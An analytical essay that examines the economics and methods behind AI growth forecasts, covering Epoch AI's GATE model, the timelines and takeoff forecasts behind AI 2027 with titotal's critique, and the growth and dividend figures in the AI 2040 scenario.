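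Golub also asked for a clearer account of what it costs to run AI systems. In GATE, a larger model needs less computing power to do a given task, whereas companies usually charge more for each word their largest models produce. Both can be true if large models solve problems in fewer steps, but Golub wanted that argument written out. Under GATE's default settings, replacing one worker takes 10^15 calculations a year in the easiest task and 10^24 in the hardest. At 2025 list prices, the hardware would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task, about $32 for a task halfway along the scale and $1 million for the hardest. Tasks that AI has only just learned can need up to 100,000 times more computing power, but this extra requirement disappears as training grows. The scale also covers physical work, so GATE replaces builders and miners with computing power alone and leaves out the cost of robots.

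Golub also called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Epoch AI's evidence is that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, which supports the time scale but gives little indication of how steeply costs rise. Within the ranges Epoch AI allows, adding as many chips in a year as already exist could cost anywhere from 2.3 to 156 times the list price. But Golub fairly replies to his own criticism that modelling has to start somewhere, and that an explicit formula gives people something to argue about.

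Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasoned that even if AI could do all remote work, which he took to be a quarter of all work, there would be too little time to automate physical jobs or reinvest the gains. When they lowered the 55 percent in the parameter table to 40 percent in the online version, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, and Fradkin found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could matter so much. Even with the most pessimistic training requirement the site accepted, Benzell got 10 percent growth in 2030. He objected that a model should allow for a future without a takeoff.

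Epoch AI replies that adding more and more bottlenecks may just force the model to produce the result a sceptic wants. That's a reasonable worry about choosing constraints after seeing the output, but it doesn't answer Benzell's objection, because a model that gives fast growth at nearly every available setting can't help anyone decide whether fast growth is likely. Some of the missing constraints are also ordinary features of economies. *On Not Feeling the AGI* points to regulatory, legal and social frictions, which matter most in the years before any takeoff. Epoch AI acknowledges leaving these out, and it also leaves out things that would speed growth up, such as AI-driven research outside the AI industry.

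Fradkin thought GATE was most useful for helping technologists and economists understand each other, since each group can now see which of the other's numbers it rejects. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional and recommends using them for broad patterns rather than precise predictions.

### When the model invests far more than people do

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will be 0.9 percent of world output in 2026, 1.3 percent in 2027 and 1.4 percent in 2028. GATE's planner starts by investing 24 percent of world output, about 27 times the 2026 estimate. Reducing the expected return to research barely changes the planner's starting investment. Adding uncertainty about automation lowers it to about 15 percent, still 17 times the 2026 estimate.

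Epoch AI concludes that GATE is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against AI's harms. It points out that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so AI that could do all their work would be worth an enormous investment. In GATE's production function, doubling the workforce with the same capital raises output by 57 percent, or about $63 trillion a year at the 2025 level of output. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by six months would break even, ignoring the delay before the gains arrive.

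But a company that expects to keep a tenth of the gain could justify investing $25 trillion only if that brought full automation forward by five years. It would also have to raise the money from people who may doubt that full automation is possible, and who could face new taxes or regulations if it happened. The planner has none of these problems, so a company could sensibly invest much less than the planner even if GATE described the technology perfectly.

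Saving is another constraint. Benzell argues that users should be able to set the saving rate, because actual saving depends on who receives the income and on government policy. GATE can't capture this because it models an average household, and it allows a quarter of the world's output to shift into AI overnight. Epoch AI's own launch article for GATE lists the immediate jump in AI spending, which it put at 20 percent of output, among the model's unrealistic predictions.

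*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. The best investment rate generally rises over time when AI only automates tasks, because the benefits arrive gradually, but it falls when AI only speeds up innovation, as ideas get harder to find. GATE includes automation but not general innovation, yet its planner invests a huge amount immediately. The best time to invest therefore differs between the two models even when the benefit comes from automation in both.

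The gap is better evidence against GATE's starting conditions than against investors. GATE's planner knows the cost of automating every task, controls all the world's chips and can direct all its savings. No real investor has that knowledge or control. Still, actual spending is rising toward the level in GATE. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports estimates that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. If AI investment's share of world output doubled every year from 2026, it would reach about 15 percent in 2030, but Goldman Sachs expects the share to level off long before that.

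### Could the economy of *AI 2027* pay for its AI?

We can check a scenario's spending and growth figures against GATE's equations even if GATE's planner would have chosen differently. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects global spending on AI data centres of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, the robot economy is growing fast enough by the end of 2028 to double in about a year, and AI automates most of the economy by about 2029.

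The table compares how much the stock of AI chips grows in the scenario with how much the same money would buy under GATE's default equations.

| Year | Spending in *AI 2027* | Growth of chip stock in *AI 2027* | Growth of chip stock in GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $400 billion | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 2026 | $600 billion | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
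| All three years | $2 trillion | 11.8 times | 11.3 times |

The two agree closely, so the scenario's spending and chip figures fit together. But this agreement depends on GATE's initial chip stock, which Epoch AI set at about a tenth of published estimates because AI developers can't use all the world's hardware. With ten times as many chips at the start, $400 billion would multiply the stock by only 1.4 in 2025.

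The world can easily afford this spending, since $1 trillion is less than 1 percent of its output, but investors may not provide it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, found that OpenAI could match the scenario's $100 billion in annualised revenue by mid-2027 only if AI agents brought in two thirds of it. GATE's planner would invest far more than investors do in the scenario, so the scenario's low spending just before a boom also depends on investors not foreseeing it, which is easy to believe.

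The growth figures are harder to reach. Suppose that spending rises to $1.6 trillion in 2028, half of all computing power goes to training and software keeps improving by 70 percent a year. In GATE, AI could then do just under 40 percent of tasks by the end of 2028. With free automated tasks, mobile workers and unchanged capital, as in the growth table above, this would allow growth of about 17 percent a year from 2025 to 2028. That growth would be extraordinary, but AI would still be well short of doing most of the work. Growth above 30 percent a year in GATE requires 50 to 70 percent automation.

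Even if investors suddenly spent $17 trillion in 2028, more than ten times as much as they otherwise would, adjustment costs would absorb most of the money. The chip stock would grow 3.7 times instead of 2.2 times, and AI could do only about 4 percent more of all tasks.

More efficient software could make up the difference. GATE limits the total improvement in software efficiency to 10,000-fold. If software reached that limit by the start of 2028, AI could do more than 80 percent of tasks by the end of that year with the scenario's original spending. *AI 2027* describes a software explosion in which algorithmic progress becomes fifty times faster by September 2027. But Epoch AI says GATE can't produce one unless the whole economy also grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 percent a year. GATE can therefore match the scenario's spending and approach its level of automation only if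 the user adds the software explosion by hand, and the evidence for that explosion has to come from outside the model.

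## Did AI 2027's models test its story?

Kokotajlo and colleagues published five forecasts alongside *AI 2027*, on compute, timelines, takeoff, the goals of AI systems and the security of AI companies. According to the *Research* page that introduces them, the story "relies on several key forecasts". This could suggest that the team built the models first and that the story passed their tests. Whether the forecasts tested the story depends on when the team made each one and on whether any result could have changed the story.

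The claims to be tested are mostly about 2027. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, OpenBrain's AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January of that year. In March the company has a superhuman coder, and 200,000 copies of it do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. By June, algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as people alone could make it. The compute forecast covers the chips needed for this, the timelines forecast covers the March date, and the takeoff forecast covers the months that follow.

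### Which came first

The team wrote most of the story before doing most of the modelling. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and did it again. They chose 2027 because it was then Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). He thought AI systems mainly lacked practice at long tasks, and a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. The timelines forecast extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons, but the team had nearly finished writing when METR published them. Kokotajlo said METR's graph "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines".

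Lifland said on AXRP in August 2026 that the team did much of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. Moving the story by a year, or making its takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. The takeoff work did influence how far apart the milestones are, but otherwise, Lifland said, these two forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

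Kokotajlo gives the models somewhat more credit. After going over the history with Lifland, he wrote that the team had worked on the story and the forecasts in parallel for months and had edited both. He said they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had given very different results and convinced them that 2027 was not plausible.

The two accounts are compatible, because a late check still tests the story if somebody would have acted on a bad result. But the modelling conflicted with the story once, when it and other new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team considered shifting the story by a year and decided against it, because the work would have taken a long time and changed none of the implications. That was reasonable for a story about a plausible year, but it means that only a result strong enough to make 2027 look implausible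 would have changed the date. Lifland's account doesn't suggest that the team searched hard for such a result. He estimates that the timelines model took about 5 percent as much work as the story, and he thinks that almost none of the people who reviewed the story's later drafts looked at the model.

### The timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) try to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive. To meet their definition, an AI must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a leading company's best engineer, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for each of its research engineers with 5 percent of its computing power.

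The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend, using the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time rather than the usual 50 percent. This horizon was 15 minutes for the best public model in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that it was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. They disagree about how long the horizon has to be. Jurkovic's central estimate is 1.5 working months, while Lifland's is ten working years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

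They also had to decide how the trend would continue. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to steady exponential growth, 45 percent to faster growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, and 10 percent to slower growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer. He recalled on AXRP that he thought the trend should probably accelerate, but he saw little empirical support for this and knew many people disagreed, so he gave the first two options equal weight.

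Finally, AI speeds up its own development. In Lifland's central case, algorithmic progress rises from 1.1 times the unaided pace at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress, so total progress speeds up by less. The table shows what these central values imply for Lifland's ten-year requirement, counting from March 2025. It leaves out two small adjustments, one for the coder's cost and speed and one for the lead of companies' internal models over public ones.

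| How the horizon grows | Lifland's weight | Without AI speed-ups | With speed-ups, as coded | With speed-ups, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 37 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45% | 73 months | 38 months | 48 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 168 months | 88 months | 109 months |

The last two columns differ because of a programming error found later. The end of 2027 is 33 months after March 2025, so with these values a superhuman coder arrives by then only if the trend accelerates and AI also speeds up research. The model's published median for Lifland's settings, August 2027, lies between the first two rows of the "as coded" column, so it depended heavily on how he divided the weight between those two rows. Jurkovic's lower requirement makes 2027 easier to reach, since even steady doubling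 meets it in 45 months before counting any speed-up.

Lifland trusts the other method, called "benchmarks and gaps", more. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and then adds months for each gap, meaning an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. For the ability to work without automatic feedback, Jurkovic added 3 months, Lifland 6, and the professional forecasters from FutureSearch 18. The method's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After they allowed for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033.

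### A curve with a fixed end

The accelerating form has a property that matters more than any of the measurements. Suppose that the first doubling takes t months and that each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

t × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = t × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

When d is below one, d^n shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total time can never exceed t/(1 − d). If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, the limit is 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months. By then the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, whatever its starting length.

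| Months elapsed | Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Horizon, starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.1 | 10 | 256 hours | 15 microseconds |
| 52.7 | 20 | 131 working years | 16 milliseconds |
| 57.5 | 30 | 134,000 working years | 16 seconds |
| 59.1 | 40 | 137 million working years | 4.6 hours |
| 60 | No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the model, the limit is 45 months, at the end of 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic's range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling gives limits from spring 2027 to autumn 2032, and AI speed-ups bring all of these dates forward. The 10 percent reduction in each successive doubling time is just as important. With a 15 percent reduction the limit would be 30 months, and with 5 percent it would be 90, yet the original model used exactly 10 percent in every accelerating run.

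The model was therefore unlikely to force a rewrite of the scenario. Once Lifland had given 45 percent of the weight to a curve that ends in the late 2020s at central settings, a large share of the simulations was bound to produce a superhuman coder around then, even if METR had measured a much shorter horizon in 2025. The model would have made 2027 look implausible only if Lifland and Jurkovic had started from different beliefs about the shape of the trend.

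### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model and its code. The team paid titotal $500 for the errors the critique exposed and answered in detail later that year in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal found the case for an accelerating curve thin. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them, which supposedly tilts the trend towards acceleration. titotal pointed out that this works the other way. If older models waited longer for release, then more time passed between the training of old and new models than their release dates suggest, and real progress was slower than it looks. Lifland agreed and dropped the argument. Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from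 one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

titotal also found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since we wouldn't expect an ordinary expert to do a task that takes a person a thousand years. The team replied that AI gets as much time for a task as a person would need, so it only has to beat people at tasks of every length. They now think they should have given acceleration more than a 45 percent chance. Their reply answers titotal's objection, but it only supports acceleration at some point, which is a much weaker claim than a 10 percent shortening that starts in 2025.

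titotal also worked out how the curve behaves near its end. At central settings, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, far too little time for a company to add many chips, researchers or data. Even around Lifland's ten working years, a doubling takes less than four weeks before any help from AI. The formula might still be a fair approximation at shorter horizons, but Lifland's own range for the requirement extends to 1,200 years.

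titotal reported that a reader had run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival moved to 2035, but the most common date was still the middle of 2026. The team accepted the mathematics but replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how able the AI already is. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, as they assumed, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a good defence of the formula, but it also confirms that the measured horizon has very little effect on the end date. That date comes from the current doubling time, which was a compromise between conflicting trends, and from the 10 percent, which was a guess.

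The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. The code implied that in 2022 AI tools had slowed research to about 0.6 times its pace without them, whereas Jurkovic estimated that they made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024. The accelerating curve also missed METR's earlier measurements. The team traced most of this to a bug. To find the speed-up halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the code took √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the square root only to the part above one, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Fixing this moved the median about nine months later and made the accelerating curve fit the past much better, though the steady one fitted worse. The team admitted that luck played a large part in the better fit, because they had not run this check before publishing. Comparing a model with the past is about the easiest test there is, so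 its absence suggests that the model had been tested very little before anyone used it to support the story.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted Lifland to correct a larger error. As Lifland explained on AXRP, the model assumed that doubling the speed of research doubles the pace of progress, which ignores that ideas get harder to find as research advances. Lifland allowed for these diminishing returns in a May 2025 update to his write-up with Jurkovic, and that change alone delayed the median by 13 months. After the team addressed all the problems that Johnson and titotal raised, the median for Lifland's settings had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55 to about 30 percent.

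Some of titotal's objections concern differences between the write-up and the code. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, which puts the date when AI matches the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's range runs from September 2025 to January 2031. The team replied that the fit had informed these judgements and that the write-up did list them, but they made the wording clearer and left RE-Bench out of their next model. The fit also depended on a guess by Lifland and Jurkovic that scores would level off around 2.0. They wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference, which is true of the ceilings they tried, but those were all well above 1.5, the score they count as matching the best humans, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach that score.

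The best-known picture of the forecast, a curve rising through METR's data points, did not come from the model either. The team drew it separately. They meant each doubling to be 15 percent easier than the last, instead of 10 percent, and a bug distorted the result. Members of the team then cited new AI systems that landed on the curve as early, weak support for their prediction. They later apologised and explained that Lifland had run out of time to plot a real simulation. They also said the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so the same data would have supported short timelines more strongly on a correct graph. That seems right, but people were still comparing new data with a curve that the model had not produced.

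titotal's most important point is that other curves fit equally well. METR's graph had only 11 measurements. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other has a horizon of a few months at that date. With six such curves, each backed by a plausible story about which data to trust, titotal got arrival dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from within a year to never. The team agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. If the data can't choose between the curves, then the modellers' arguments about the shape of the trend have to do it, and those arguments were the weakest part of the original write-up.

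### Choosing the number blind

Lifland chose the 10 percent for the original model because it seemed roughly reasonable. For its successor, he first wrote down how hard he thought each successive doubling would be, at horizons from short tasks to very long ones, without looking at what these judgements implied for the curve. He then looked for the parameter that best matched them.

Lifland's judgements didn't fit the formula well. He expected acceleration to become substantial between tasks of several weeks and tasks of several months. It seemed to him that a four-month project needs much more planning and correction of mistakes than a one-month project, while a four-hour project is not so different from a one-hour one. The formula shortens every doubling by the same proportion, so it accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He found no other formula that was as simple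 and fitted better, so he kept this one. In his central estimate, each doubling takes 0.92 times as much growth in effective compute, measured in powers of ten, as the one before. In the original model, which used calendar time, changing 0.90 to 0.92 would move the end of the curve from 45 to 56 months.

He also gave some weight to past data, which counted against extreme values such as 0.7. He was uneasy about this because he would expect the trend to accelerate eventually whatever the past data looked like, so fitting the parameter to them felt a bit like cheating. His unease seems excessive, because past data can show that a particular curve accelerates too early even if they can't show whether the trend will eventually accelerate.

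Blinding helps prevent a forecaster from picking a number because it gives the desired date, which is a serious risk for someone who has spent more than a year on a story set in 2027. But the number is still one person's judgement. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether someone with different intuitions and an equally good fit to the past could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree more closely on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean. The exercise does show whether Lifland's beliefs about the difficulty of long tasks are consistent with his beliefs about dates, and it lets other people enter their own. According to the AI Futures Project, the successor model puts automated coding about three to five years later than the original, largely because AI speeds up research less before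 that point.

### What the forecasts constrained

The compute forecast constrained the story more than any other forecast did. Its author, Romeo Dean, expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold. The production figure has a basis outside the story, because it comes from suppliers' plans for memory and for the advanced packaging that joins it to the chips. Dean describes the parts on production and ownership as relatively independent of the scenario, and the parts on how OpenBrain uses its chips as far more conditional on it. He does assume that AI will help to design chips in 2027, which raises the performance of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of Nvidia's H100. Without that assumption, the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2027 would be about 5 percent smaller, so the story has hardly affected this part of the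 forecast.

If suppliers had planned a much slower expansion, the story's training runs would have had to be smaller. Lifland noted, however, that the team could adjust the compute figures after writing without changing much else. A failed check would therefore probably have changed little of the plot.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* constrained the story loosely. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, so it can't test that date. For each later milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help and divided by how much AI speeds them up. They estimated that people would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with a 15 percent chance that this step takes no time. If AI makes research five times as fast, four years become just under ten months, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. Lifland based the speed-ups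 on rough calculations and surveys. He considers the estimates of unaided human time the weakest part of the method, because it's hard even to know how to ask people about them.

Kokotajlo recalled that this work helped the team choose the milestones and the speed-up at each, but neither he nor Lifland could clearly remember whether it changed the pace of the story. The forecasts also differ somewhat. When the superhuman coder arrives, research is 4 times as fast in the story, 5 times in the takeoff forecast, and 5.5 or 8.5 times in the timelines model, depending on the forecaster. The ranges are wide enough to include all four values, so the forecasts would have ruled out very little.

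The team wrote out several hypotheses about the goals of the story's AI systems and used the one they thought most likely. The security forecast confirmed their view that China would probably manage to steal OpenBrain's model, and shaped some details of the theft. The work on goals and the security forecast are both structured judgements, with no calculation that could have contradicted the plot.

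The date in the title had the least support from modelling. It came from Kokotajlo's view in early 2024, and much of the weight in the accompanying model went to a curve that would have ended at about the same time from almost any starting point. Events are a better test of the date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the team estimated that events were progressing at about 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace.

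None of the five forecasts covers the wider economy, so they don't test the million robots a month at the end of 2028 or the robot economy that doubles in about a year.

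## Could the economy of AI 2040 grow as fast as described?

The AI Futures Project's next major scenario, *Plan A*, published in July 2026 under the title *AI 2040*, includes figures for the wider economy. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, but the two countries delay it until 2040 while AI as capable as human experts spreads through the economy. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing power and stop all new training runs, then resume training under a negotiated agreement.

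*AI 2040* predicts what the deal would lead to, but doesn't predict that the deal will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, America "makes only good choices" in the story while everyone else behaves naturally. So someone who thinks China would never sign can still ask whether the economy would grow as described if it did.

### What doubles every year

AI 2040 describes a 200-fold rise in world output during the 2030s. The AI Futures Project writes in a footnote that output would grow even more without the agreed limits on AI progress and robot production. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the scenario, describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year".

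Read literally, that means the growth rate doubles every year, from 3 percent to 6 and then to 12. After ten years, the economy would be almost 9,000 times larger, compared with 1,024 times if the economy itself doubled every year. The 200-fold rise rules out the first reading and is somewhat slower than the second, with growth averaging 70 percent a year and output doubling every 16 months.

Growth probably starts below that average. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, disputes a figure of 50 percent for 2032. If growth is 10 percent in 2030, 25 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2032, the economy must grow 92 percent a year from 2033 to 2039, nearly doubling annually, to reach 200-fold growth.

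A news report on the trading site Webull gives more of the scenario's figures. At one point, 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed. This equals the working hours of about 5 billion people at 2,000 hours a year, more than the world's workforce. AI's share of labour reaches 85 percent by 2035. Companies need permits for computing power and robots, and the US government pays most of the permit fees to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". The table compares the dividend with output, assuming 270 million adults and a US economy that starts at $33 trillion in 2029 and follows the uneven growth path above.

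| Year | Dividend per adult | Total | US output compared with 2029 | Dividend as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $12 trillion | 2.1 times | 18% |
| 2035 | $1 million | $270 trillion | 15 times | 56% |
| 2040 | $10 million | $2,700 trillion | At least 200 times | At most 41% |

If growth were a steady 70 percent from 2030, the dividend's share in 2035 would be 34 percent instead of 56 percent. Total permit fees have to be larger than the dividend, which is only part of them.

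Permits could raise that much money if governments kept robots scarce. A robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock earns about $260,000 a year, and a mass-produced one might cost $30,000 to build. If the government allows fewer robots than companies want, companies will bid up the price of permits until most of the difference goes to the government. At those values, the 2035 dividend equals the difference earned on about 1.2 billion robots in the United States alone, though permits for computing power would supply part of it.

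Even so, AI's income might not cover the dividend. If labour kept its present 60 percent of income and AI earned 85 percent of that, AI would earn 51 percent of output. This would pay for the dividend if growth is steady but not if it comes late. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also predicts that AI companies will be the biggest winners in the new economy. There would be enough income for both the dividend and the companies' gains only if growth comes early or if machines earn a much larger share of income than workers do today.

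The 200-fold rise is also an average. According to the footnote, the average human's real wealth rises by about the same factor, partly because of the dividend. But the United States pays adults outside the United States and China an average of only $1,200 a year. For about 4 billion people, that totals $4.8 trillion a year, or 40 percent of what Americans receive in 2032 and less than 2 percent of what they receive in 2035. Most people's gains would have to come from growth in their own countries.

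AI's 85 percent share of labour could mean that AI does 85 percent of tasks at no cost and people move to the rest. In that case, the formula for unautomated tasks limits the rise in output to 15-fold at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 and 44-fold at the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use. Output in 2035 is 15 times its 2029 level on the uneven path and 24 times on the steady one. Both are well within the limit at 0.5. At 0.3, the uneven path barely fits, and the steady one does not fit unless people also become much more productive at the work they keep.

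### How fast can machines build machines?

The AI Futures Project published supplements on the scenario's economics and computing power, along with an interactive growth explorer. Krier describes the economic model as moving from AI that can perform tasks to robots that replace almost all labour, and then to capital that reproduces itself. One of the writers, discussing *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* with readers, argued mainly that fast exponential growth follows from any reasonable model once AI can run the whole supply chain for robots and chips.

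The earlier input-output estimate, that a fully automated economy could double in about a year, is a separate check on that last step. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, so they show how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make more of each.

Two industries are enough to show the method. Steelworks make steel, factories turn steel into machines, and both need machines. Labour is free. One machine in a steelworks makes 10 tons of steel a year, and one machine in a factory turns 10 tons of steel into one new machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. An economy with 100 machines grows fastest with 50 in each industry. The steelworks make 500 tons of steel, the factories turn it into 50 machines, 10 old ones wear out, and the economy ends the year with 140. It grows 40 percent a year and doubles in about two years. No other split can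 sustain faster growth, because machines in the larger industry would stand idle.

The full calculation does the same for 398 US industries. It looks for the growth rate g at which

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials and services used up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment that has to be in place. The solution gives the fastest sustainable growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy.

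The main version includes the cost of automation. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it hardly ever stops. A server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces more than a hundred workers, if a middle estimate of the human brain's computing power is right. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but the growth rate doesn't depend on it much. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years, because factories and power plants are what limit growth.

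| What the calculation includes | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, equipment used as much as today | 84% | 14 months |
| Cost of robots and computing added | 75% | 15 months |
| Equipment used as hard as in a national emergency | 120% | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy, and building delays | 80% | 14 months |
| People also consume part of the extra output | 38% | 26 months |
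| *AI 2040*, average for the 2030s | 70% | 16 months |

Rows two through five each add something to the row before. If equipment ran every hour of the week, growth in the last two versions would be 159 and 77 percent. The scenario's average growth rate is therefore close to the maximum for an economy that reinvests everything. It is well above the rate for an economy where people consume more, unless machines run almost constantly. A similar calculation for 18 rich countries gives comparable maximum rates, so the result is not specific to the United States.

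### Getting up to speed

No economy could start growing at its maximum rate straight away. Suppose that 90 of the 100 machines in the example are in steelworks and can't be moved. The factories build only 10 machines in the first year, just enough to replace those that wear out. If every new machine goes to the factories, the economy has 100 machines after one year, 109 after two and 134 after three, when the two industries are first in balance. The first doubling takes a little over four years and the second about two.

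The United States has the same problem on a larger scale, with too many shops and offices and too few foundries. Energy output is a reasonable measure of the economy's size during the change, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. The first two columns below give the calculation's results, assuming that equipment is used heavily and consumption never falls below today's level. The last column extends each path to ten years at roughly the growth rate it is approaching.

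| Conditions after full automation | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after | Rise after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No building delays, all extra output reinvested | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | About 300-fold |
| Half-year delays, all extra output reinvested | 4.1 years | 6.0 years | About 30-fold |
| Half-year delays, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | About 13-fold |

Growth exceeds 200-fold only in the first row, where every power plant starts working as soon as it is paid for. The number of robots is less of a constraint. Starting from almost none, it passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

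Fast growth is harder to achieve in *AI 2040* than in these simulated economies. The simulated economies start with every job automated, whereas people in the scenario still do 15 percent of the work in 2035. Governments in the scenario also limit robot production, which should keep growth below the physical maximum. However, companies would start building for an automated economy before automation was complete, which would shorten the transition.

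The calculation also leaves out all technological progress beyond automation, so better technology would have to close the gap. Turning a 30-fold rise into a 200-fold one takes an extra 21 percent growth a year for ten years, including growth from the additional capital that better technology makes possible. That is about ten times the long-run growth rate of output per person in the leading economies. Expert AI equivalent to billions of workers might achieve this, but the claim then depends mainly on the speed of invention, which input-output tables can't confirm.

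Limited natural resources are another reason the economy would need new technology. With today's methods, building up enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. At ten times today's size, miners would be mining ore with about 0.15 percent copper, compared with 0.5 percent now. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium, which is plentiful in the Earth's crust, can replace copper in most wiring. But these estimates stop at a tenfold economy, and the scenario's economy is 20 times larger than that. Most of its growth would have to come from better products or from materials and energy sources that are little used today.

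The dividend adds to the difficulty because it draws on the same output as investment. If Americans spent a dividend worth half of everything the country produced, at most the other half would be left for new factories, as in the table's last row. People who suddenly receive $1 million a year could plausibly save most of it for the first few years, but a growth rate near the maximum requires them to do so for the whole decade.

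### Krier's objection

Krier doesn't believe the economy would grow 50 percent in 2032. He compares the scenario to "a highly leveraged bet", because it stacks one disputed assumption on another and bases drastic policy recommendations on them. He objects that the model moves far too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to deploy and built into the way organisations work, and then too quickly again to machines that reproduce themselves. He also doubts that permit revenue could pay every American $1 million a year.

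The writers replied that Krier "just asserts" they have the economics wrong and doesn't engage with their published arguments for fast diffusion and explosive growth. They also rejected parts of his summary, saying that they don't think AI companies would receive all the profits and that they expect their policies to cut those companies' profits sharply in the short run. One of them later suggested that Krier doesn't really expect AI to surpass people, and that most of his other disagreements follow from this.

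A reader answered that one can expect superintelligence and still doubt that the economy will change so fast, for example because people may pay extra for human-made things. The writer replied that the dispute usually comes down to different expectations about AI capability, though people like to attribute it to real-world bottlenecks. The writer found it very hard to imagine a coherent story in which vast numbers of AIs think at 100 or 1,000 times human speed and little changes.

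That reply works against someone who expects small effects forever, but Krier's sentence about robots is about delay, and even the writer wondered whether Krier might accept 50 percent growth later. If the boom started three years late and then followed the same path, the economy would be about 28 times larger at the end of the 2030s instead of 200 times. Licensing rules, liability cases and slow customers could easily cause a three-year delay.

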